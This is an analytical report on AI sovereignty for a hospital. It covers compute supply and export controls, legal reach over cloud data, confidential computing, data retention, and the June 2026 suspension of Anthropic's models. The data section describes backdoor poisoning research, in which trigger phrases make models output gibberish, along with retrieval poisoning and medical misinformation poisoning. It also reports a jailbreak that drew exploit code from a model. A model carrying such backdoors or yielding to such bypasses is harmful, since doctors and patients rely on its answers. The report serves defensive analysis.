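High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. It is the tightest constraint on Huawei, China's main designer of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit, so a failed memory stack generally means replacing the whole accelerator.

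Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip, and a driver lets the operating system use it. Both keep working if the designer stops sending updates, but the owner gets no more security patches, and new models may need newer software. Nvidia's accelerators accept only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature, so the owner cannot simply write a replacement. Switching to another designer's chips can mean working with worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

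Power can be lost quickly but is slow to obtain. AII's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) reports that at meetings in London, Brussels and Washington in late 2025, every conversation about data centres began with grid connections, generating capacity and transformers. Cruzes adds that nobody can move compute freely, because the new site also needs enough power, cooling and network capacity. An organisation that loses its data centre may therefore still have working servers but no site that can run them.

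### Location, ownership and the make of the chips

Governments that announce a national data centre usually stress its location. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, ask three questions about a country's compute:

- How much of it is on the country's territory?
- What is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
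- What is the nationality of the companies whose accelerators do the work?

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a study of nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. The providers had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres, and 132 of these regions had accelerators. Those 132 were in only 33 countries, of which 24 had hardware for training and nine had hardware suited only to inference. The count leaves out private data centres, government supercomputers and smaller clouds, so a country missing from it may still have accelerators.

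A data centre's location decides which country's police and inspectors can enter it. The owner's nationality matters because both American and Chinese law can oblige companies to hand over data stored abroad. The chip designer's nationality matters most for future chip purchases.

Classifying data centres by owner can still be misleading. Stargate UAE would count as Emirati, although two American companies will run it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* classifies by operator instead, and finds that American companies operate 48% of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment value. This is an initial estimate from public data, and investment is only a rough proxy for computing capacity. If the estimate is close to right, the US government has a way to regulate, through these companies, many chips that have already left the country.

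Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reviewed "sovereign" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. The packages offer more domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange the customer's dependence instead of removing it.

### The memory needed to run a large model

How much compute an organisation must hold depends mainly on whether it wants to train models or only run them. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, while running the model (inference) only reads them.

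Memory sets the minimum for inference, since the weights must fit in the accelerators' memory to run at a useful speed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 TB, or 1,000 GB.

A common server holds eight accelerators. If each has 192 GB of memory, the server has 1,536 GB. The model fits, with 536 GB left for working memory, which holds intermediate results for every request in progress. Eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips, at 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB. The model still fits, but the remaining 128 GB will limit how many doctors can use it at once and how long their documents can be.

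Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 GB, which requires at least 15 of the 192 GB accelerators and therefore two servers. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces this to 1,400 GB, which fits on one server, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, because it keeps corrections and running averages as well as the weight itself. For a trillion weights that is 16 TB, which fills the memory of 84 accelerators, and finishing in a reasonable time takes thousands more. The Chinese company Meituan reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. A hospital can own enough compute to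 run a model of this size, but it would not be sensible for it to own enough to train one.

### How long the chips last without spares

Suppose an embargo stops all replacements, and 9% of the surviving accelerators fail each year. Out of 1,000 accelerators, the number left after three years is

1,000 × 0.91³ ≈ 754.

To have 1,000 at the end, the owner would need to start with about 1,327.

The 9% is an assumption, but Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 gives it some support. Over 54 days, faulty accelerators and accelerator memory interrupted training 220 times on a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, or about nine interruptions a year per 100 chips. Permanent losses are probably rarer, since engineers can return some chips to service after a reset or repair, and few hospitals would run their chips as hard. At a loss rate of 4% a year, 885 of the 1,000 would survive.

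Averages like these are less reassuring for an organisation with one server. A server with eight 192 GB accelerators can lose two and still hold the trillion-weight model, because six hold 1,152 GB, provided that engineers can reconfigure the software to spread the weights over six chips. At a 9% annual failure rate, the chance that at least six of the eight survive three years is about 69%. With 141 GB chips, the server needs all eight, because seven hold only 987 GB, and the chance that all eight survive three years is about 10%.

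With a second server of the larger kind, the chance that at least one can still hold the model rises to about 90% if chips fail independently. They may not, because a cooling fault can ruin everything in a rack, which is a reason to put the second server in another building. Fans, power supplies and network parts also fail, but they are easier to stockpile.

The surviving chips can run the same model in the third year as on the first day, but their owner can no longer keep up with organisations that can still buy chips.

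### Export controls reach installed machines

US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on selling certain chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

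The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. This makes it easier for the five countries to host American-owned chips than to own chips themselves. For example, a Malaysian hospital needs an American licence to get its own advanced chips, while an American cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia does not.

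The rule also covers remote access. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 reach the threshold. That is a small data centre by current standards, and the rule adds together the compute of sites that share work over a network.

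The provision on changes of use may matter most to an owner. It applies when chips exported for a permitted purpose later start serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

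Washington can influence how a foreign company uses the chips it already owns by threatening to restrict its future purchases, even if the installed chips would keep running and Washington has no technical means of stopping them. A company that will need new accelerators in two years has a strong reason to comply now, while one with ample spares and a model it is content to keep could hold out for longer.

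C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, finds that restricted Nvidia chips reach China despite these controls, through universities and through transshipment in South-East Asia. Smuggling may help a large country endure an embargo, but a public hospital probably can't rely on it.

### Location checks and the alleged off switch

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and to supply documents. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No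 backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

The regulator published no technical proof, so the allegation remains unproven. But a chip designer can restrict hardware through software. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia built in that limit before sale, which is very different from restricting chips already in a customer's data centre. An owner can block the most obvious way to add a limit later by refusing updates.

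The tracking proposals have advanced further. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced chips to carry security mechanisms before export, which could include periodic location checks, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. By November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review. The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet it.

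The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer would still be free to add one.

The leading method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip shows that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A slow reply proves little, because congestion can also delay a signal.

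In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judge a central system of this kind, backed by physical inspections, to be the most robust option. They think it would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but that its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. They want a certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

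On 30 November 2026, before the law required it, Nvidia announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

A location check requires a chip to respond to an outside signal, so it cannot work on a machine that runs disconnected. It does not give anyone the power to stop the chip. If such checks become a condition of sale, a ministry that wants to run its machines in isolation should negotiate for physical inspections instead before it buys.

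### What a domestic chip supply buys

China has gone further than any other country in replacing American accelerators. One example is Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to estimate that it would hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these match roughly 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost at $6.4 billion.

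If each copy of a trillion-weight model took 16 chips, the 910Cs could run more than 6,500 copies at once. The site could also train a large model. Epoch AI's figures imply about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 30% of that rate, the site would take about 48 days to complete 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. The US government cannot remove any of this compute by refusing to license an Nvidia chip or by giving orders to an American cloud operator.

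Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The main problem is chips, since China has plenty of electricity. Huawei's 910C does about 0.76 times an H100's work, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times, and Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

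Estimates of the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output vary widely. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the gap is much larger, and that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. It also calculates that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. On either estimate, China has good reason to keep buying American chips while it can.

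Chips sold under a domestic brand can also contain foreign parts. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend chips and found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. An embargo on those suppliers would not stop Horinger's installed machines, but it would make their successors harder to build.

Few countries could copy even this much. Most can choose only whose chips to depend on. If a hospital replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's, the Chinese government rather than the US government could interrupt its next order. This dependence may be acceptable for inference on the hospital's own premises, because that needs only 16 working accelerators.

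### Threats that local compute answers

Local compute protects strongly against withdrawal by a cloud operator, but only temporarily against an export ban. It works only if the owner has operational control of the machines. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) warns that governments can overestimate their control, because important operations may still require a vendor's keys, proprietary software that assigns work to the machines, or data centres abroad. The hospital would need saved copies of the firmware and drivers, its own administrators, a few spare accelerators and fuel for the generator. It would also need model weights it is allowed to keep, a working sign-in and local copies of its records.

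Local compute reduces the risk of compelled disclosure by removing one important party with access to the records, the cloud operator. Log services and remote support staff may still see them. Keeping data encrypted while it is processed on rented chips is a partial alternative. Owning chips helps against unwanted terms or behaviour only because it gives the hospital somewhere to run a model that the supplier cannot change.

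Local hosting hardly reduces the risk of tampering, theft or an agent exceeding its authority. Poisoned weights, for example, give the same bad answers in the hospital's basement as in a rented data centre. Theft may even become easier at first, because the hospital takes over security work that a large cloud company probably did better.

Two servers in separate buildings are a reasonable fallback for scan bookings. The hospital can test this setup by unplugging every outside link and checking whether its own staff can book a scan within four hours.

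## Data: who can read it and who can alter it

Spare servers can keep scan bookings going, but protecting patient records depends on who can read or change each copy, and an AI system makes more copies than most of its users realise.

### The data an AI system creates

| Data | What it contains | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text and images from which the model learned | The developer, which rarely publishes all of it |
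| Fine-tuning data | Examples that adapt a finished model to one customer's work | The customer, and the provider if it does the training |
| Retrieved documents | Records and guidelines that software looks up and adds to the prompt | The customer, often on a rented cloud |
| Prompts | The question, instructions and retrieved text | The application supplier, the cloud operator and the model provider |
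| Outputs | Answers and requests to tools | The same three, and any system that receives the answer |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers that represent what a passage means, so that software can find similar passages | Whoever runs the search database |
| Logs | Who asked, what the model received and what it did | The customer, the cloud operator and often a monitoring company |
| Backups | Second copies of any of these | A backup provider, sometimes for years |

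Embeddings are easy to overlook because they look like noise. In 2023, researchers at Cornell University reconstructed text from its embeddings, recovering 92% of short, 32-token passages exactly (tokens are word fragments). A hospital should therefore protect embeddings of patient notes as carefully as the notes themselves.

Even if a system keeps all this text secret, its metadata can reveal sensitive information. Kakkad and colleagues list metadata as a separate thing to protect, including the length and timing of prompts and the identifiers attached to them. An observer who sees a burst of requests from an oncology ward about one patient number may be able to infer that the patient has cancer.

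### Location, law and keys

Data residency, jurisdiction and key custody are easy to confuse. Data residency is where a record is stored. Jurisdiction is whose law applies to the people who control it. Key custody is who holds the encryption keys that make it readable. A hospital's record can be stored in Paris by a company that is subject to a court in Virginia, and encrypted with a key that the hospital holds.

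France's national health data platform, the Health Data Hub, had the first of these without the other two. The government set it up in 2019 to support medical research and put it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Sénat's *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*, the summary of a 2025 inquiry, calls the decision "a clear error" because US law applies to Microsoft wherever its servers are. According to documents the inquiry obtained, a French alternative appeared to meet the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Hosting with Microsoft was supposed to be a two-year stopgap, but six years later the platform had not moved. A witness in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026) said the platform had since chosen Scaleway, a French provider.

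Other countries besides the United States have laws that reach abroad. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a French Senate report on a procurement bill, also describes China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges citizens and companies to help the intelligence services at home and abroad, and a 2023 Indian law that lets the state demand personal data without telling the people concerned. Under a 2023 EU regulation on criminal evidence, an authority in one member state can similarly order a cloud provider to produce data, wherever the provider stores them.

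### How a US order reaches a record in France

The CLOUD Act of March 2018 settled a dispute that had reached the US Supreme Court, over whether a US warrant could make Microsoft hand over emails stored in Dublin. Congress decided that it could. A request for the contents of a file now runs roughly as follows:

1. Investigators ask a US judge for a warrant. They must show probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. They can get some other records, such as a subscriber's name, with less.
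2. They serve the warrant on the provider and not on the hospital. The provider must produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is.
3. The provider can object. The Act gives it a specific right to do so if the customer's government has an agreement with Washington, as Britain's and Australia's do. Otherwise it can appeal to comity, the principle that a court should weigh another country's interests against its own.
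4. If the court upholds the warrant, the provider must comply or risk punishment for contempt. A separate order can forbid it to tell the customer.

The second step depends mostly on the meaning of "control". An American parent company that can fetch a file from its French subsidiary's server controls that file, even if no American employee has ever opened it. Richard adds that the Act can apply to non-American companies with American customers, so it may also cover a French provider with a large US business.

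Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A provider that loses at the fourth step may therefore have to break either the foreign country's law or EU law.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government collect foreign intelligence without suspecting a crime. The targets are foreigners outside the United States, and the government needs no individual warrant for them. Instead, a special court approves the rules of the programme as a whole, usually once a year. The government can also require a provider to help with ongoing collection, whereas a CLOUD Act warrant normally reaches only what the provider already has. Ordinary patients are unlikely targets, but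 a hospital that treats ministers and army officers holds records of obvious intelligence value.

A European hospital can use an American cloud in full compliance with the GDPR and still be exposed to a US order. The European Commission considers data protection adequate at US companies certified under the 2023 Data Privacy Framework, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, the second time because it found US intelligence collection disproportionate and the legal remedies too weak. A lower EU court rejected a challenge to the current framework in September 2025.

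### What Microsoft said under oath

The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists two witnesses for 10 June 2025: Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that one question concerned data from UGAP, the purchasing body that serves French schools and town halls. Asked whether he could guarantee that this data would never go to the US authorities without French consent, Carniaux replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it," according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*.

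He also said that Microsoft commits by contract to resist requests that are not well founded, demands a precise justification for each request, and tries to send the authorities to the customer instead. According to him, its published reports showed no European company affected in recent years. Lagarde added that since January 2025 Microsoft had guaranteed by contract that European customers' data stays in the EU while it is stored, transmitted and processed. That guarantee covers where the data is located, but the senators had asked about jurisdiction over it.

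A second parliamentary inquiry put the question to Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) in May 2026, again under oath. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records their answers. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said the company had never disclosed a French public body's data to a foreign authority, and had disclosed private companies' data in one case in three years. Asked repeatedly whether Microsoft would be legally required to comply once its appeals had failed, she did not say yes or no, but offered a written answer. AWS called the question hypothetical. Google's representative said it complies with valid orders from judges in any country where it operates. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, took Microsoft's and AWS's responses as a yes, which seems fair, since a company based in the United States can hardly plan to defy a US court.

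The companies' record is still useful evidence. If Microsoft's figures are right, CLOUD Act disclosures of European customers' data are rare, and the company has reasons to fight them. The figures are much less informative about section 702, because US law restricts what companies may publish. Google, for example, reports FISA requests only in broad bands, such as 0 to 500. A future administration could also depart from past practice. Chatelain pointed out that the US government had already used legal tools built for counter-terrorism to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court.

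Based on the tests of power and precedent, a European hospital should take the threat of compelled disclosure seriously but should not assume that it happens often. A contract makes disclosure less likely, but only a technical barrier can leave the provider with no readable data to hand over.

### Keys protect stored records, not prompts

AWS's representative offered the Assemblée a technical defence, saying that a company can hand over only what it can access and that AWS's servers give its operators no way to see customers' data. De Bilbao likewise said that Microsoft cannot provide data if customers keep the encryption keys in their own vault.

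For stored records, this argument is strong if the customer really holds the keys. Many cloud services offer "customer-managed" keys that are stored in the provider's own key service, where the customer sets the rules but the provider runs the machines. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, told Richard that encryption does not protect adequately against foreign law, mainly because the keys are usually in the cloud too. If the hospital keeps them on a device in its own building, an order served on the provider should yield only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data. However, if the hospital loses the keys, it can no longer read its records.

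During inference, the chips do arithmetic on the prompt. Ordinary encryption destroys the pattern that this arithmetic depends on, so a model given ciphertext would produce nonsense. To summarise a patient's kidney results, the software must fetch the key from the hospital's vault, decrypt the record and send it to the machine that runs the model, which needs it in readable form.

In its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, the European Commission asks buyers to check that only the customer has effective control over cryptographic access to its data. A rented database can meet this criterion, but an ordinary rented model cannot, because whoever runs it has the plaintext while the model processes the request.

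### Confidential computing

There are two ways round this. One, confidential computing, lets the machine decrypt the prompt but shuts out the people who run the machine. It works in four steps:

1. The processor sets aside part of its memory and encrypts whatever it stores there with a key that never leaves the chip. The cloud operator's administrators and operating system cannot read that memory. Nvidia's accelerators, from the H100 on, can join the protected area over an encrypted link.
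2. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software loaded into the protected area.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a private key that traces back to its manufacturer. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The hospital's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the software it expects. Only if both are right does it release the decryption key, over a connection that ends inside the protected memory.

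The hospital now has to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud operator's staff, because the signature is only as reliable as the maker's design, firmware and protection of its signing keys. Most buyers use chips from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which are all American companies, so the technique reduces exposure to US law but doesn't remove it. The hospital must also trust the software. Attestation proves which program is running, but a program that copies prompts to a log can still have a valid signature.

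In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this technology, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server so that the attacker can fit a device between the processor and its memory. The devices cost from about $50 to a little under $1,000. The researchers used them to read protected data from Intel and AMD processors and, in some cases, to extract the keys behind attestation. Someone with those keys can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protected accelerators, which rely on the processor beside them. Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to resist such physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia recommended physical security as well.

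The makers have a point, because few criminals can walk into a data centre and open a server. But the cloud operator can, and confidential computing is supposed to exclude the operator. It is unclear whether a US court could force an operator to fit such a device. Such an order would demand much more than a copy of a file, and none is publicly known. A hospital that worries about this can put the protected machines in a building that it or a trusted domestic firm guards.

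Homomorphic encryption is an alternative to confidential computing that lets a machine compute on ciphertext, so the operator never sees the prompt and no chip maker has to vouch for the hardware. It is much slower. THOR, a system published in late 2024, took about ten minutes on one accelerator to process 128 tokens with a language model of 110 million weights, which normally takes a fraction of a second. Newer systems are faster, but a trillion-weight model is about 9,000 times larger than the one THOR ran. Confidential computing usually slows a large model by less than a tenth. For now, homomorphic encryption suits narrow jobs, such as looking something up in a database without revealing the query.

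The table shows what a US order served on the provider could obtain under five arrangements for the hospital's assistant.

| Arrangement | Stored records | Prompts during inference |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud in France, provider holds the keys | Readable | Readable |
| The same cloud, hospital holds the keys | Ciphertext | Readable |
| The same cloud, hospital's keys and confidential computing | Ciphertext | Protected if the chip, the software and the building are sound |
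| French provider without US ties | Outside the direct reach of a US order | Outside the direct reach of a US order |
| Hospital's own machines | No provider to serve | No provider to serve |

French authorities could still serve orders on the last two, so a newspaper might prefer the third row to the fourth.

### When the supplier wants to keep the prompts

"Readable" in the second column matters less for the many business customers who have negotiated zero data retention, under which the model provider deletes each prompt and answer as soon as it has returned the answer. The provider would then have none of last week's prompts to hand over under a warrant.

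In June 2026 Anthropic ended that arrangement for its most capable models. With Claude Fable 5 it began to retain all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies the rule on the grounds that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. A cyberattack split into a hundred harmless-looking requests can be detected only by viewing them together. Anthropic also wants to catch people who use customers' stolen credentials, which is in the customers' interest too. It says that it does not train on business data without explicit permission.

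The rule creates a new store of the hospital's patient information. If its doctors send 500 requests a day, Anthropic holds about 15,000 prompts and their answers at any time. Anthropic could be ordered to hand them over, or someone could steal them. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's current policy page, also allows longer retention during a safety investigation or where the law requires it.

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to look at the traffic. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy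 a month earlier. Anthropic planned to phase in its system from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention, though Anthropic can modify or withdraw this arrangement.

The compromise changes who keeps the records, which reduces the risk of compelled disclosure by the model provider. It does not restore the old position, because the data still exist for a period in an account probably held with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Anthropic's software must be able to read them to scan them. The original conflict also remains, since a supplier needs stored data to detect patterns, while a hospital that promises its patients confidentiality would prefer that nobody outside keep any.

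Running a downloaded model on the hospital's own machines avoids the conflict, though the hospital then has to watch for misuse itself. Kakkad and colleagues suggest sending identifiable records only to approved machines and allowing de-identified or synthetic material to go elsewhere. Doctors could then use a rented frontier model for questions that don't require a patient's name. This approach depends on thorough de-identification, which is hard for free text because a rare disease and a home town can identify someone as surely as a name.

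### Who can alter the data

Someone who wants to alter the system's behaviour needs write access to data the model will use. The hospital can usually list who has that access, except for training data, most of which developers collect from the open web, where anybody can write.

Tampering with training data is called data poisoning. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of that assumption up to then. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added a fixed number of poisoned documents to each model's training data. The documents trained the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase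 appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, of which the poisoned documents made up some 420,000:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

For the smallest model, trained on about 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high, yet the attack worked about equally well. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

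Headlines often left out the result's limits. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and it is harmless compared with subtly wrong medical advice or insecure program code. The researchers did not establish that 250 documents would be enough to plant those. Their largest model was also small by current standards, as Kimi K3 has about 215 times as many weights. Developers filter their data and train models further after the first stage, which may weaken what an attacker planted. The attacker also has to get the documents into the collection. The study gives good reason to think that size alone does not protect a model, but it is weak evidence about how easily someone could poison a leading one.

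Researchers at New York University tested a threat closer to the hospital's worry by replacing 0.001% of a training set's tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models gave more harmful answers but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests, so a buyer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. A filter that checked the models' answers against a database of established medical facts caught about 92% of the harmful ones. The hospital could run such a filter on any model, even without access to its training data, though hidden behaviour in finished weights is a harder problem.

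The hospital has much more power over its own fine-tuning data, mainly because there is so little of it. Suppose that it has 20,000 examples, that 250 are bad, and that a doctor checks 200 at random. The chance that she comes across at least one bad example is

1 − (1 − 250/20,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

If the same 250 were hidden among the 260 million documents of a large training set, checking 200 of them would find a bad one about 0.02% of the time. The calculation assumes the doctor would recognise a bad example, which a careful attacker would try to prevent.

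Retrieved documents are probably the weakest point. Many people and systems can add or change them, and the changes take effect immediately, without any training. In PoisonedRAG, published in 2024, researchers added five false texts per question to a database of millions, and the models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Those texts were written to match particular questions, so an ordinary error would do less damage. But one altered dosing guideline in the hospital's library could mislead every doctor who asks about that drug, and the assistant would cite the hospital's own document.

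Most of the remedies are ordinary record-keeping. The hospital can restrict who may change guidelines, require a second person to approve each change, and keep old versions on storage that the same administrators cannot overwrite. It can ask the assistant a fixed set of questions with known answers after every change to the library. The log should record which version of each document the model received, so that the hospital can find the patients affected by a bad one. A different administrator should keep a copy of the log, because an intruder who can edit both the guideline and the log can hide the change.

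## Models: rented access, downloaded weights and home-trained systems

A hospital that controls its records still depends on whoever holds the model that processes them. The holder may be an American company that rents out access, or the hospital itself if it keeps a copy of the weights on its own disk. The table compares five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can withdraw it | Who can change it | What the customer can inspect | How the customer can adapt it | Who can copy it |
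|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's API | The supplier or its government | The supplier | Answers only | Instructions, and fine-tuning if the supplier offers it | The supplier |
| Supplier's model in the customer's cloud account | The supplier, the cloud operator, or the government of either | The supplier and the cloud operator | Answers and the network traffic around them | Instructions, and fine-tuning if offered | The supplier |
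| Licensed weights on the customer's machines | The supplier can end the licence but may be unable to stop the machines | The customer, unless the supplier locks the weights | The weights, if the supplier leaves them readable | As far as the contract allows | The customer, though the contract usually forbids it |
| Open weights | Nobody, once the customer has a copy | The customer | The weights, but seldom the training data | Freely, within the licence | Anyone |
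| Model trained at home | The owner or the home government | The owner | Everything, including the training data | Freely | The owner |

An API (application programming interface) is the connection the hospital's software uses to send prompts and receive answers. The supplier can retire a model or alter its filters without changing anything the hospital owns.

Running the supplier's model in the hospital's own cloud account can keep patient data away from the model's developer. But the developer can still withdraw the model, and the cloud provider can also end the service.

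Licensed weights vary most in how much control they give the customer. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada sell models that customers run on their own machines. Google offers its Gemini models for disconnected data centres, but hides the weights from the customer with confidential computing, which can also protect a hospital's prompts from a cloud operator. Before signing, a hospital should ask whether the software must contact the supplier to renew its licence, because the hospital is still renting the model if it stops working without a renewal.

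### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that fast, so it disabled both models for everyone.

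An administration official gave Axios the government's reasons. According to Axios' *Scoop*, another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or bypass its safeguards, and the administration had already failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within weeks.

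Anthropic understood the complaint to be about Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the day of the order, Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, revealed nothing dangerous and did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

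Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the Amazon report was a poor reason to withdraw Fable. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal of revenue at stake. The official's other argument, that the government needed time to protect its systems, did not depend on the Amazon report. However, it would have applied equally to hostile Americans, whom the order did not cover.

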